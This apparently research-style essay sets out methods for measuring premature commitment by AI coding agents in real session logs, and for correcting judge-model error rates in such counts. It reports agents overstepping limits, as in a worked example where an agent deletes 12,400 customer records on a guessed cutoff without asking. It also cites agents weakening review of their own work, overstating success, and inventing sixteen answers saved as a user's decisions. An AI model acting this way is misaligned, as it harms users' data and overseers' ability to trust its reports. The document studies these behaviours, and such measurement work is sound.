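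Detecting a change in a rate takes more data than measuring the rate itself. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 4,670 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a fall from 6% to 4% would take about 1,900 sessions in each period. A team that reads 500 sessions a month would have a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points on the difference between two months, so it would often miss a two-point fall or mistake noise for one.

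The overall rate can also change when the agents' behavior does not. Between April and September, Claude Code's share of SWE-chat sessions fell from 85% to 69%. If Claude Code failed in 4% of sessions and other agents in 10%, that shift alone would raise the overall rate from 4.9% to 5.9%. To separate changes in behavior from changes in the mix of sessions, researchers can apply each month's rates to one fixed mix of products and tasks, and report the result alongside the raw rate. They can also follow a panel of the same users from month to month. This makes changes easier to detect, because each person's habits largely cancel out, but the panel slowly becomes more experienced than the general user population. Replacing part of the panel each month is a sensible compromise.

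### Who can sample what

Providers have the best sampling frame because they can list every session on their product, including abandoned ones, and draw from it at random. In the Copilot study, Liu, Qiu and colleagues protected users by collecting only times, token counts, tool names and whether each call succeeded, with no prompts, model outputs, code or tool arguments. These data are enough to choose strata, work out selection probabilities and measure clustering, but they can't be used to identify premature commitments because they don't show whether a request was under-specified. They also cover only two code editors and only users in the United States.

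Anthropic also has a model classify the content of sessions. In a later study of Claude Code, the company analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people this way. For privacy reasons, its staff could not inspect the data behind its autonomy study by hand, and its system dropped groups of similar actions that came from too few customers. This filter could remove the rare and unusual uses in which an irreversible guess might appear. Without manual inspection, there is also no direct way to check the model's labels against human ones on the same sessions.

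Companies that use agents, or build them on someone else's model, see only their own sessions but can learn more about each one. They can link an agent's calls into complete sessions even when the model's provider can't, and they can check the project files for the missing information. They can also ask an employee what a request meant within hours of it being made. Such a study would be the best available evidence about that company, but very weak evidence about others. Staff who know someone will read their sessions may also write more careful requests.

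Outside researchers mostly depend on volunteers for session logs. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), for example, uses public logs and covers 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. It reports severe cases of agents weakening review of their work without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and of agents overstating their success in 1.8%. No one has published a comparable per-session rate for premature commitment on a named dataset. Transluce warns against using these data to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random part of them.

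A provider could combine these strengths by drawing a random sample from its full list and asking the selected users whether outside reviewers may read those sessions. Many would refuse. If 300 of 1,000 agreed and 6% of their sessions contained the failure, the rate among all 1,000 could in principle be anywhere from 1.8% to 71.8%. The provider's records narrow this range a good deal because they also cover the users who refused. For instance, if users with long sessions refuse more often, the researchers can give more weight to the long sessions they did get. They can't correct for differences that the records don't show, such as a user refusing because the agent did something embarrassing.

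## How can a log show that an agent committed too early?

Once researchers have a sample of sessions, someone has to read each one and decide whether the agent committed prematurely. That decision depends on what the agent could have known when it acted, what it left unresolved and how hard the action was to undo, but many logs record only part of this.

### What a log has to contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (its reasoning, tool calls and their results) and outputs (what it delivers and the grader's score). The execution record may be enough to find out what an agent is capable of, but judging whether it cheated also requires the full instructions. Judging whether it committed too early requires the inputs, the execution and some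 record of what later happened to the work.

| What the log should contain | What a reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The full request, with attachments and earlier messages | Whether the request had a gap |
| System instructions and harness settings | Whether the agent was free to ask |
| Files, tools and permissions available at the time | Whether the agent could have found the answer itself |
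| Actions and their results, in order | Which consequential action came first |
| Questions and stated assumptions, with their timing | Whether the agent guessed silently |
| The user's replies, including clicks on approval buttons | Whether the user filled the gap or accepted the risk |
| Later edits, reversals and restored backups | Whether the guess did any harm |

Missing context tends to make agents look as if they committed too early. If a user explained on Friday what "old" means and the log starts on Monday, a reviewer will wrongly think the agent guessed. Tang and colleagues found a similar error when they checked 100 of their model's first-pass labels by hand. The model sometimes labeled the agent as at fault without enough evidence, because the log lacked a project file or some of the tool calls. They also cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping 5,000 characters per turn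 in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones, so an assumption stated halfway through a long turn could be lost.

The files available at the time are probably the hardest item to recover. A list of commands shows which files the agent opened, but not which others it could have opened. In a software project, researchers can often use the version history to restore the saved files as they stood at a given time. Inboxes, shared drives and live databases rarely have an equivalent. Tang and colleagues recommend saving snapshots of the project during sessions, because in many of their episodes the conversation revealed a failure but not its cause. Kirgis and colleagues warn that what the agent saw can be difficult to reconstruct even in a controlled test, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider each supply part of it.

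According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), nearly all logs contain the messages and the model's responses, and some may also record tool results, file operations and network requests. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey 90 studies and compare logging methods partly by whether they capture reasoning and permissions. Reasoning text isn't needed to judge whether an agent committed too early, because that depends on what the agent could have known. But an agent that writes "the user didn't say how old, so I'll assume three years" has noticed the gap, so its developers need to work on its willingness to ask rather than its attention. Wang and colleagues also caution that a detailed log isn't necessarily sufficient evidence. The fact needed to judge premature commitment may be in a file nobody opened or in the user's head,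 and more lines of tool output won't reveal it.

### A procedure for reading a log

A reviewer can work through a session in six steps.

1. Reconstruct what the agent knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, just before it acted.
2. List the readings of the request that were still open and would lead to materially different results.
3. Check whether the context settled the choice between them.
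4. Find the first consequential action that depended on that choice.
5. See whether the agent asked a question before that action, or stated its assumption in time for the user to object.
6. Record what happened afterwards as a separate item.

It helps to list the readings that the request leaves open before looking closely at the agent's action. A reviewer who starts from an action, such as a deletion, will tend to search the request for a gap that explains it, and can find one in most requests.

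Suppose an office manager writes, "The customer database is getting slow, please delete the old customer records." The agent can use the database and a folder of company documents. At 10:03 it lists the columns of the customer table, including each account's opening date and last order date. At 10:04 it counts customers by the year of their last order. At 10:05 it deletes the records of the 12,400 customers who have not ordered for three years, and at 10:06 it reports removing 12,400 old records with no orders in three years. The manager replies "thanks" and closes the session.

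The agent had the request, the columns and the counts, and it could have read the documents. "Old" could refer to the last order or to the opening of the account, and the cutoff could be three, five or seven years. A five-year cutoff would have removed 7,100 customers and a seven-year cutoff 2,900, so the readings differ materially. If the documents don't specify how long to keep records and the manager has never asked for this before, the context doesn't determine which reading the manager meant.

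The counts at 10:04 changed nothing, so the deletion at 10:05 is the first consequential action. The agent asked no question before it, and stated the cutoff only at 10:06, after the records were gone. If it had sent the same sentence at 10:04 and waited for a reply, the agent would have passed the fifth step.

Weighing the delay from a question against the harm from a wrong guess leads to the same verdict, even without a precise estimate of the chance of error. If the manager can restore last night's backup in an hour and a question takes two minutes, the agent should have been about 97% sure of the three-year cutoff before acting. Without a backup, it should have been even surer. Nothing in the log justifies that much confidence, so the agent committed too early even if the manager would have chosen three years. The log contains no complaint, but it doesn't show whether the choice caused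 harm.

Small changes to the log would change the verdict. If the folder had contained a policy of keeping records for seven years, the agent's mistake would have been failing to look for it rather than failing to ask. If the agent had moved the 12,400 records to an archive and explained how to restore them, its guess would have been acceptable. If the manager had written last week that customers count as old after three years without an order, the agent would have made no mistake.

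### LHAW's labels on the same log

Pu and colleagues had a judge model check LHAW's trials for 21 faults in how agents ask questions. Two of these faults resemble premature commitment. "Premature execution" means the agent starts critical actions before asking the necessary questions. "False confidence" means it states or shows an assumption without seeking validation.

The first label could not apply to the customer database case, although the agent did exactly what the label's name suggests. The definition requires that the researchers removed several highly critical pieces of information, and this task lacks only the meaning of "old". The same rule excludes 38 of the 100 LHAW tasks based on MCP-Atlas, which lack only one piece each. The second label would apply, but it would equally fit the agent that archived the records and said so, because its definition does not depend on whether the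 user can easily undo the action.

The judge also has an answer key that lists which pieces of information the researchers removed, how critical each one was and whether an agent could have guessed it. A reviewer reading a real log has to work this out through the first three steps.

The published rates are also limited because they cover only trials in which the agent asked at least one question. Pu and colleagues group the two labels with a third, for asking too few questions, and report that this group affected between 21% (GPT-5.2) and 31% (Gemini 3 Flash) of these trials. The agent in the customer database example asked no questions, so its trial would not be counted.

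### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Searching for complaints is much quicker than reading every session this way, but it can miss most premature commitments. Suppose 80 of 1,000 sessions contain a premature commitment and half of the guesses turn out to be right. Users complain about 20 of the 40 wrong guesses, quietly repair 12 and never notice 8. In another 30 sessions, users change their minds and write something that reads like the same complaint. A researcher who counts complaints will find 50 sessions, but only 20 of them contain a premature commitment. The search therefore misses 60 of the 80, which is twice the difference between the two totals.

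A count of complaints can also fall without the agent getting better at judging when to ask. If a new model asks no more often but guesses right three-quarters of the time, users complain about 10 wrong guesses and the count falls from 50 to 40, but the agent still commits prematurely in 80 sessions.

Silent failures seem to be common, at least in chat. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. One of the most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", in which the response addresses a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. This pattern is the closest to an agent misreading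 a request.

The 79% overstates the problem for agents. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log could not show a later complaint. Among conversations with more than one turn, 50% of failures were invisible. The share could be even lower for coding agents, because visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that something doesn't work. Nobody has measured the share for agents, but if half of the wrong guesses in Tang and colleagues' sessions drew no complaint, the number of misread requests per 100 sessions would rise from roughly 9 to 18.

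Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was nearly inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The change in behaviour is more informative. Responses labelled as answering without clarifying the request fell from 39.5% of the originals to 21.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and those labelled as making a silent assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. Many of these guesses were presumably harmless.

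Developers complain about some kinds of failure more than others. Tang and colleagues expect their logs to capture overreach and violated instructions fairly completely, because developers tend to object to these in words. A developer who sees a small coding fault may just fix it in the editor without complaining.

### Hiding the ending from the reviewer

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows it happened, can make a guess look worse than it was when the user replies angrily. The bias can also favour the agent, since a reviewer who has read "thanks" may find the three-year cutoff reasonable.

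The remedy is to show the reviewer the log in stages. Another person or a program marks the consequential actions and cuts the log just before each one. The reviewer reads up to the cut and lists the interpretations of the task that are still possible, without knowing which one the agent chose. The reviewer then sees the action and records a final verdict before reading the rest of the log and noting the outcome.

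Even when a session is cut off before the agent's action, reviewers can sometimes infer how it ended. If every session in the sample ended in a complaint, reviewers will soon work that out, so the sample should include plenty of uneventful sessions, with no mark to show why each was chosen. Project files must date from the time of the action, because the current versions may contain the correction. The program that cuts the sessions must also treat them all alike, because cutting only before actions that users later reversed would reveal the ending.

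Two systems for rerunning recorded coding sessions already use parts of this approach. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scoring criteria for each task before the judge sees any new agent's attempt, so the criteria can't shift to suit that attempt. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) hides all user messages, real and simulated, from the judge that scores an agent's success. However, both judges assess results rather than decisions, and they apply goals drawn from the complete recorded session. Assessing a decision would require goals based only on the information available when it was made.

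Researchers can measure hindsight bias by randomly assigning reviewers to read either the full log or one with the ending removed. If reviewers call 38% of actions premature without the ending and 50% with it, seeing the ending has raised the rate by 12 percentage points. Some of that increase may not be bias, because a user's later explanation sometimes points to a convention that was in the project all along. A reviewer who missed the convention should be able to add a note, but the count should still use the original verdict to keep hindsight from affecting it.

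### Asking users what they meant

A reviewer can judge whether the request left the cutoff open, but only the office manager knows which cutoff they wanted. Researchers could ask a random sample of users within a day or so, while they still remember. The sample should include users who never complained. Researchers should ask "what did you want 'old' to mean?" rather than "did the agent get it wrong?", which invites a complaint. The possible answers should include "I hadn't decided", because the agent can't have misread a preference the user didn't have at the time.

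If 200 users each answer a question about one of the agent's guesses and 70 say they meant something else, the share of wrong guesses (*W* in the earlier formula) is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 42%. Comparing these answers with the logs would also show how many wrong guesses users did not complain about. Users can also say whether they would have welcomed a question, which helps estimate the burden of asking one.

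Users are subject to hindsight bias too. A developer who has seen infinite scroll and disliked it may sincerely remember having wanted page buttons from the start. Researchers can avoid this by asking a few randomly chosen users, as soon as they send a request, to write a sentence about the result they expect, and by keeping that sentence from the agent. However, writing the sentence may make some users notice what they left out and send the agent a correction. Whichever way researchers collect users' answers, they should use them to assess the outcome rather than to judge the agent's decision.

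### Checking whether users kept the work

Users who fix a mistake without telling the agent still leave traces. They undo a change, restore a backup or send a second email asking people to ignore the first. Someone who checks the customer database a week later may find that 9,500 of the 12,400 deleted records have been restored, exactly the number that a three-year cutoff deletes and a seven-year cutoff keeps. That would be good evidence that the agent guessed wrong, even though the user thanked it at the end of the log.

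Such traces are harder to interpret in programming. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-chat that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into the developers' saved versions. Misread requests can explain only a small part of that loss, because developers also discard experiments, rewrite working code and replace one draft with another. Faulty code can also survive because nobody has noticed the problem. Survival is therefore most useful as a measure for particular actions with an obvious reversal, such as a deletion followed by a restoration, and adds little as an average over all code.

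### Replaying a session from the decision point

Researchers can also rerun the session. They restore the database to its state at 10:04, add a message saying "three years" to some runs and "seven years" to others, and let the agent continue. Comparing the results shows whether the missing information mattered. Several runs with no added message would show whether the agent usually asks for that information. If it asks in 12 of 20 such runs, its silence in the original session was partly due to chance.

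This works well for one decision. But if the agent then takes a different path, the user's recorded messages no longer fit the conversation, and something has to reply in the user's place. SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf use language models for this.

Wu and colleagues turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into replays. They kept only sessions with a public project they could restore, a clear goal and a result they could check locally. For each one, they wrote instructions that tie the user's original follow-up messages to conditions. After each agent turn, the simulated user speaks if a condition holds and otherwise stays silent. Across seven models, the simulated users conveyed 71% to 74% of the original requests, by a measure that allows for partial coverage. When four people compared pairs of real and simulated conversations, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time,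 where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the simulated users were plausible, but not that they would ask for what the real users wanted.

Kim, Wu and Kim replace the list of messages with a model of the user's intents, the criteria for satisfying each one and the conditions under which it came up. They tested it on 89 sessions, using a judge model to score how similar each simulated reply was to the real one. Their simulator averaged 53.2 out of 100, and SWE-Together's averaged 51.3. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, the averages fell to 44.9 and 40.4, respectively. Sixteen people also read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

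The most relevant test concerned actions that the real user had objected to. In one session, for example, the agent had committed (saved to the project's history) all the pending changes without asking which ones the user wanted. Kim, Wu and Kim replayed each session with one agent told to repeat such actions and another told to avoid them. With the newer simulator, the agent that avoided them won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together's simulator the figure was 55.6%, which chance could explain. So the newer simulator responds to differences in what agents do.

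However, the score in this test is not a good measure of how an agent asks questions. It multiplies the share of goals met by (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 1), where *n* is the number of follow-up messages from the real user and *m* the number from the simulated one. If the real user sent three, an agent that meets every goal scores 100% after three simulated messages and 80% after four. A two-word answer to a sensible question therefore lowers the score as much as an angry correction. Wu and colleagues' count of user corrections avoids this because it includes only messages that correct the agent or hint at a mistake.

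Simulated users also make errors that particularly affect measurements of premature commitment. In 33.1% of SWE-WhatIf's replays, the simulated user asked for something earlier than the real user had. If that happens before the agent acts, the under-specification being studied disappears. SWE-Together's simulator asked early in only 12.9% of replays, but in 96.1% it let the agent continue at some point where the real user had stepped in.

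A replay can't establish what the user wanted at the start. When a user refined a request without learning anything new, Kim, Wu and Kim's instructions called for criteria that matched the final version. In a replay of the pagination case, the simulated developer might therefore want page buttons from the first message, even if the real developer decided on them later. The method also treats silence as acceptance, so it has the same main weakness as counting complaints. Potts and Sudhof avoided simulating replies because they saw no reason to assume the replies would be valid.

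Replays also can't show how common premature commitment is. Fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions became SWE-Together tasks, and requiring a clear goal removes many of the sessions most likely to contain a consequential gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cover ambiguous tasks poorly. SWE-WhatIf uses only sessions in which the user objected to something. Both SWE-Together and SWE-WhatIf exclude work that depends on live outside systems, where mistakes are often hardest to undo.

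### Randomly telling agents to ask

In a field experiment, a company could give a random half of its users an agent with an added instruction to ask about consequential gaps in a request, then compare how often people in each group reverse the agent's work, abandon sessions or lose time. It should randomize by user rather than by session, because someone who gets questions on Monday may write fuller requests on Tuesday.

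Suppose that users reverse the agent's work in 12% of ordinary sessions and 9% of sessions with the instruction to ask. The instruction then prevented a reversal in at least 3% of sessions. More asking could prevent at least this much harm, because the agent will still miss some gaps and some users will never notice a wrong guess. The figure also leaves out lucky guesses, so it doesn't measure the rate of premature commitment. The instruction might also make the agent more careful in general, so researchers should check whether the improvement occurs in the sessions where it asked. They need about 1,600 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if users contribute several sessions each.

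The method in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) could make such an experiment much smaller. At each step the agent rates its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete, and it asks for clarification when that uncertainty passes a threshold. On simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, this raised the F1 score for deciding when to ask by an average of 73% across five models, compared with using a single confidence score.

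In a field experiment, agents in both groups could record the uncertainty score, but only those in one group would ask the user a question when it passed a threshold. Researchers would compare only the sessions in which the score passed that threshold. If these make up 10% of sessions and all of the benefit falls in them, reversals there might drop from 50% to 20%. Detecting that drop would take about 40 such sessions per group, or 400 sessions per group in total. The threshold would need resetting first, since one that suits a test with gaps in half the tasks would probably produce too many questions in ordinary use. For irreversible actions, both groups should keep whatever confirmations the product already requires, so that the experiment doesn't remove existing protection from any user.

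## How far can an automated judge's count be trusted?

If each session took 15 minutes to read, one person would need more than two and a half years of full-time work to read the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Large log studies therefore use a judge model for most of the reading. A judge model is a language model that labels sessions according to written instructions. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, a model returns labels about 15 times faster than human reviewers do, at less than a tenth of the cost.

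A judge can be right about nearly every session and still give a misleading count if the failure is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions contain a premature commitment, and the judge flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It then flags 40 of the 50 true cases and about 48 of the other 950 sessions. It has labelled 94% of the sessions correctly, but its flags give a rate of 8.8% instead of 5%, and more than half of them are false.

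False flags are an even bigger problem for rarer failures. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will produce about as many false flags as true ones. Irreversible premature commitments may well be that rare. False flags also make improvements look smaller. If the true rate of premature commitment fell from 6% to 3%, the share of sessions that the judge in the example flags would fall only from 9.5% to about 7.3%.

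### Correcting for known error rates

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can work back to the true rate. The judge's flags consist of the true cases it catches and the non-cases it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The table shows the corrected rate when a judge flags 10% of sessions.

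| | Specificity 92% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 70% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Sensitivity 80% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 9.1% |

Specificity matters much more than sensitivity because most sessions don't contain the failure. At 80% sensitivity, lowering specificity from 95% to 92% cuts the corrected rate from 6.7% to 2.8%. At 90% specificity, false flags would account for all the flagged sessions, and the corrected rate would be zero.

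The formula can even give impossible rates. If a judge with an assumed specificity of 95% flags only 4% of sessions, the corrected rate is −1.3%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such results can mean the assumed error rates don't apply to the population being studied. A small negative result can also occur by chance.

### Why the interval has to include the judge's errors

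Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from sessions that people have labelled, so both estimates are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Apart from a small-sample adjustment, it uses the variance

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

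where *f* is the flagged rate among *n* sessions, *t* the corrected rate, *a* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ true cases, and *b* the specificity measured on *m*₀ non-cases.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 20,000 sessions, and its measured sensitivity is 80% on 100 true cases and its specificity 95% on 200 non-cases. Correcting for these error rates gives a rate of 6.7%. The interval runs from 6.1% to 7.2% if the error rates are treated as exact, but from 2.8% to 10.5% if their uncertainty is included. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so having the judge label another 20,000 sessions would barely narrow the interval. Measuring specificity on 2,000 non-cases instead of 200 would reduce the margin of error from 3.9 points to 1.5.

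Edwards and colleagues give a medical example with the same problem. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and use human labels alone. If people label 300 random sessions and the true rate is 6.7%, they will find about 20 cases, and estimating the rate from that count gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Using the same 300 labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its count gives a margin of 3.6 points, however many sessions the judge has labelled. In this example, the judge would need a specificity of about 97% for the correction to be worthwhile.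 Lee and colleagues found a similar result with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected count to beat human labels alone, although a judge was on another benchmark.

### When error rates come from somewhere else

Researchers could measure a judge's error rates once, on test logs where they know which facts are missing, and use them to correct the counts from real sessions, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid under this condition even when the failure is more common in one set of sessions than in the other.

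That condition probably doesn't hold for premature commitment. The non-cases in a test are often complete instructions, which are easy to recognise. Real non-cases include requests with trivial gaps, sensible guesses, and conversations that depend on a file the judge can't see. A judge could have a sensitivity of 80% on both the test logs and the real ones, but a specificity of 98% on the test logs and 92% on the real ones. If it flagged 10% of real sessions, researchers who corrected the count using the test specificity would report a rate of 10.3% when the true rate was 2.8%.

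*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, using limits on a judge's error rates to make estimates more precise when human labels are scarce, though this introduces a slight bias. But limits taken from test logs could still be wrong for real logs.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the agents that researchers want to compare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

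The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose two agents each commit prematurely in 6% of sessions, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% for both. Its specificity is 95% for the first agent but 92% for the second, perhaps because the second explains its reasons less clearly. If researchers correct both counts using the judge's error rates for the first agent, the second will appear to commit prematurely in 9.8% of sessions. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each model. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

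### Correcting from a labelled sample

Another approach is to have people label a random sample of the same sessions and use it to correct the judge's overall count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For a rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on all sessions − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

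If the judge flags 11% of sessions in the sample and people find 7%, it overcounts by 4 percentage points. If it flags 10% of all sessions, the method subtracts those 4 points, giving an estimate of 6%.

Researchers can use prediction-powered inference without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method remains valid even when the predictions are poor, though they may then add no precision. The labelled sessions must be a random sample or be weighted to correct for how researchers chose them.

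How much the judge helps depends on how often it disagrees with people. Suppose the sample has 500 sessions, of which the judge flags 55 and people flag 35, with 28 flagged by both. Combining the human labels with the judge's labels on 20,000 sessions gives an estimate of 6%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Human labels alone would give 7% with a margin of 2.2 points, so the judge's labels haven't made the estimate more precise.

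A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. The estimate becomes 7% + *λ* × (10% − 11%), where the weight *λ* is chosen to minimise the variance. A weight of 1 gives the original 6%, and a weight of 0 gives the human rate of 7%. Here the best weight is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 6.5% with a margin of 1.8 points. Reaching the same precision without a judge would require about 780 human labels.

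Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested, though it was also inaccurate on the biology questions, where it put Gemma 15 points ahead instead of 4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared such methods in simulations and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The lowest true rate in those simulations was 10%, so the results may not apply to rarer failures.

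Researchers can also reduce the number of human labels they need by choosing which items people check as the study goes along. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used this approach to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines with 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and the reduction could be quite different for a failure that occurs in 5% of sessions.

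A labelled sample also goes out of date. Suppose researchers reuse June's 4-point correction in September, when the true rate has doubled from 7% to 14%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it would flag about 16.2% of sessions, and subtracting 4 points would give 12.2%, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give the right answer here, but it would fail if the judge's error rates had changed. Labelling a fresh sample each time avoids both problems. Pinterest does this by sending a random subsample of its daily items to human reviewers.

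### How Tang and colleagues checked their judge

Tang and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most log studies do, but their checks don't provide the error rates needed to correct a count of premature commitments.

On its first pass, the judge extracted 29,896 episodes in which the agent had supposedly failed the developer. A second pass kept 16,118 of them (53.9%). In 36% of the rejected episodes, the judge had flagged the agent for not doing something it might have done outside the visible log. In another 20%, or about 2,700, it had flagged the agent for supposedly misreading the developer's intention, although the developer hadn't objected. In about 590 more, it had flagged the agent's way of working, such as not asking first, again with no objection from the developer.

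A study of premature commitment would need to keep the records in which the developer did not object for further review. The second pass would still be useful if it checked whether the log supported each claim, regardless of whether the developer complained.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them to be genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). This figure is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. To check how many episodes the judge missed, two people read 30 sessions and rated its coverage 0 if it missed the valid episodes, 1 if it found some of them and 2 if it found them all. The average rating was 1.77.

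A score of 1.77 out of 2 does not imply a sensitivity of 88%, because a session gets a rating of 1 whether the judge missed one episode out of ten or five out of ten. The ratings therefore can't be used to determine whether the sensitivity is closer to 90% or 60%. With a precision of 93%, the true number of episodes would be about 16,700 at 90% sensitivity and about 25,000 at 60%.

The cause labels are even less certain. On a sample of 100 records, two researchers agreed on the cause 65% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels, which the judge matched 72% of the time. Two judge models agreed on 60% of causes. The count of requests misread because of an unclear instruction depends directly on these labels.

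Even the 72% can't be used to correct that count, because it covers all the causes together. Only about 15% of episodes had an under-specified instruction as a cause, so a sample of 100 would contain about 15 such episodes. If the judge found 12 of those 15, its sensitivity for this cause would be 80%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 93%.

### How Transluce measured overstated success

Transluce's study of overstated success in coding sessions is a better model in one important respect, because it doesn't depend on users complaining. Its judge compares what the agent told the user with the evidence in the log. An agent that says all the tests passed when it never ran them has overstated its success, even if the user doesn't complain.

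The researchers began with an informal description of the behaviour and had a model, Claude Fable, expand it into a written rubric, which they reviewed and edited. The rubric has a definition, a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and a list of things that don't count. They tried it on 100 randomly chosen transcripts, read the cases flagged as severe and rewrote the rubric where it went wrong. They also compared its results with a small set of transcripts labelled by hand.

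Next, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check every case flagged as severe. For each case, it argued as strongly as it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether to overturn the original verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again. The final judge, Claude Opus 5, found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

Much of this would also work for judging premature commitment. A second model could generate arguments that the context made the request clear, that the action was easy to undo or that a question wasn't worth the interruption. Transluce's judge also marks "tough calls", where the arguments for and against are about equally strong. The rubric counts a misleading claim even if the agent later corrects it, and a premature deletion should likewise count even if the agent later restores the files.

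One of the rubric's examples is close to premature commitment. An agent was supposed to interview a user about a plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back blank. The agent made up an answer to each, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from. A study that counted clarifying questions would have credited this agent with sixteen.

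However, the second model reviewed only sessions that the first had flagged as severe, so it could remove false flags but couldn't find missed cases. Transluce doesn't report the final judge's sensitivity or specificity, and 100 random transcripts would contain only about two severe cases, too few to measure sensitivity. If the judge had a sensitivity of 80%, the true rate would be 1.6% at a specificity of 99.5%, but 0.4% at 98.5%. If it had no false flags but missed half the cases, the true rate would be 3.6%. To measure these error rates, people would have to label a new random sample, since a rubric will tend to do well on the transcripts used to improve it.

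Premature commitment is probably harder to judge than overstated success. Transluce's researchers avoided measuring behaviours such as laziness partly because it is hard to prove that an agent neglected to do something. It is easy to see in a log that an agent didn't ask a question, but showing that it should have asked requires evidence that the answer wasn't available elsewhere.

### When people disagree about what was clear

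All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. For premature commitment, people may disagree about whether the request was clear enough to act on, which would leave no agreed truth to correct towards.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 sessions. The first finds a premature commitment in 35 (7%), and the second finds one in 60 (12%), including 25 of the first reviewer's 35. If the judge flags 11% of this sample and 10% of all sessions, the corrected rate is 6% using the first reviewer's labels and 11% using the second's. Labelling more sessions would make both figures more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

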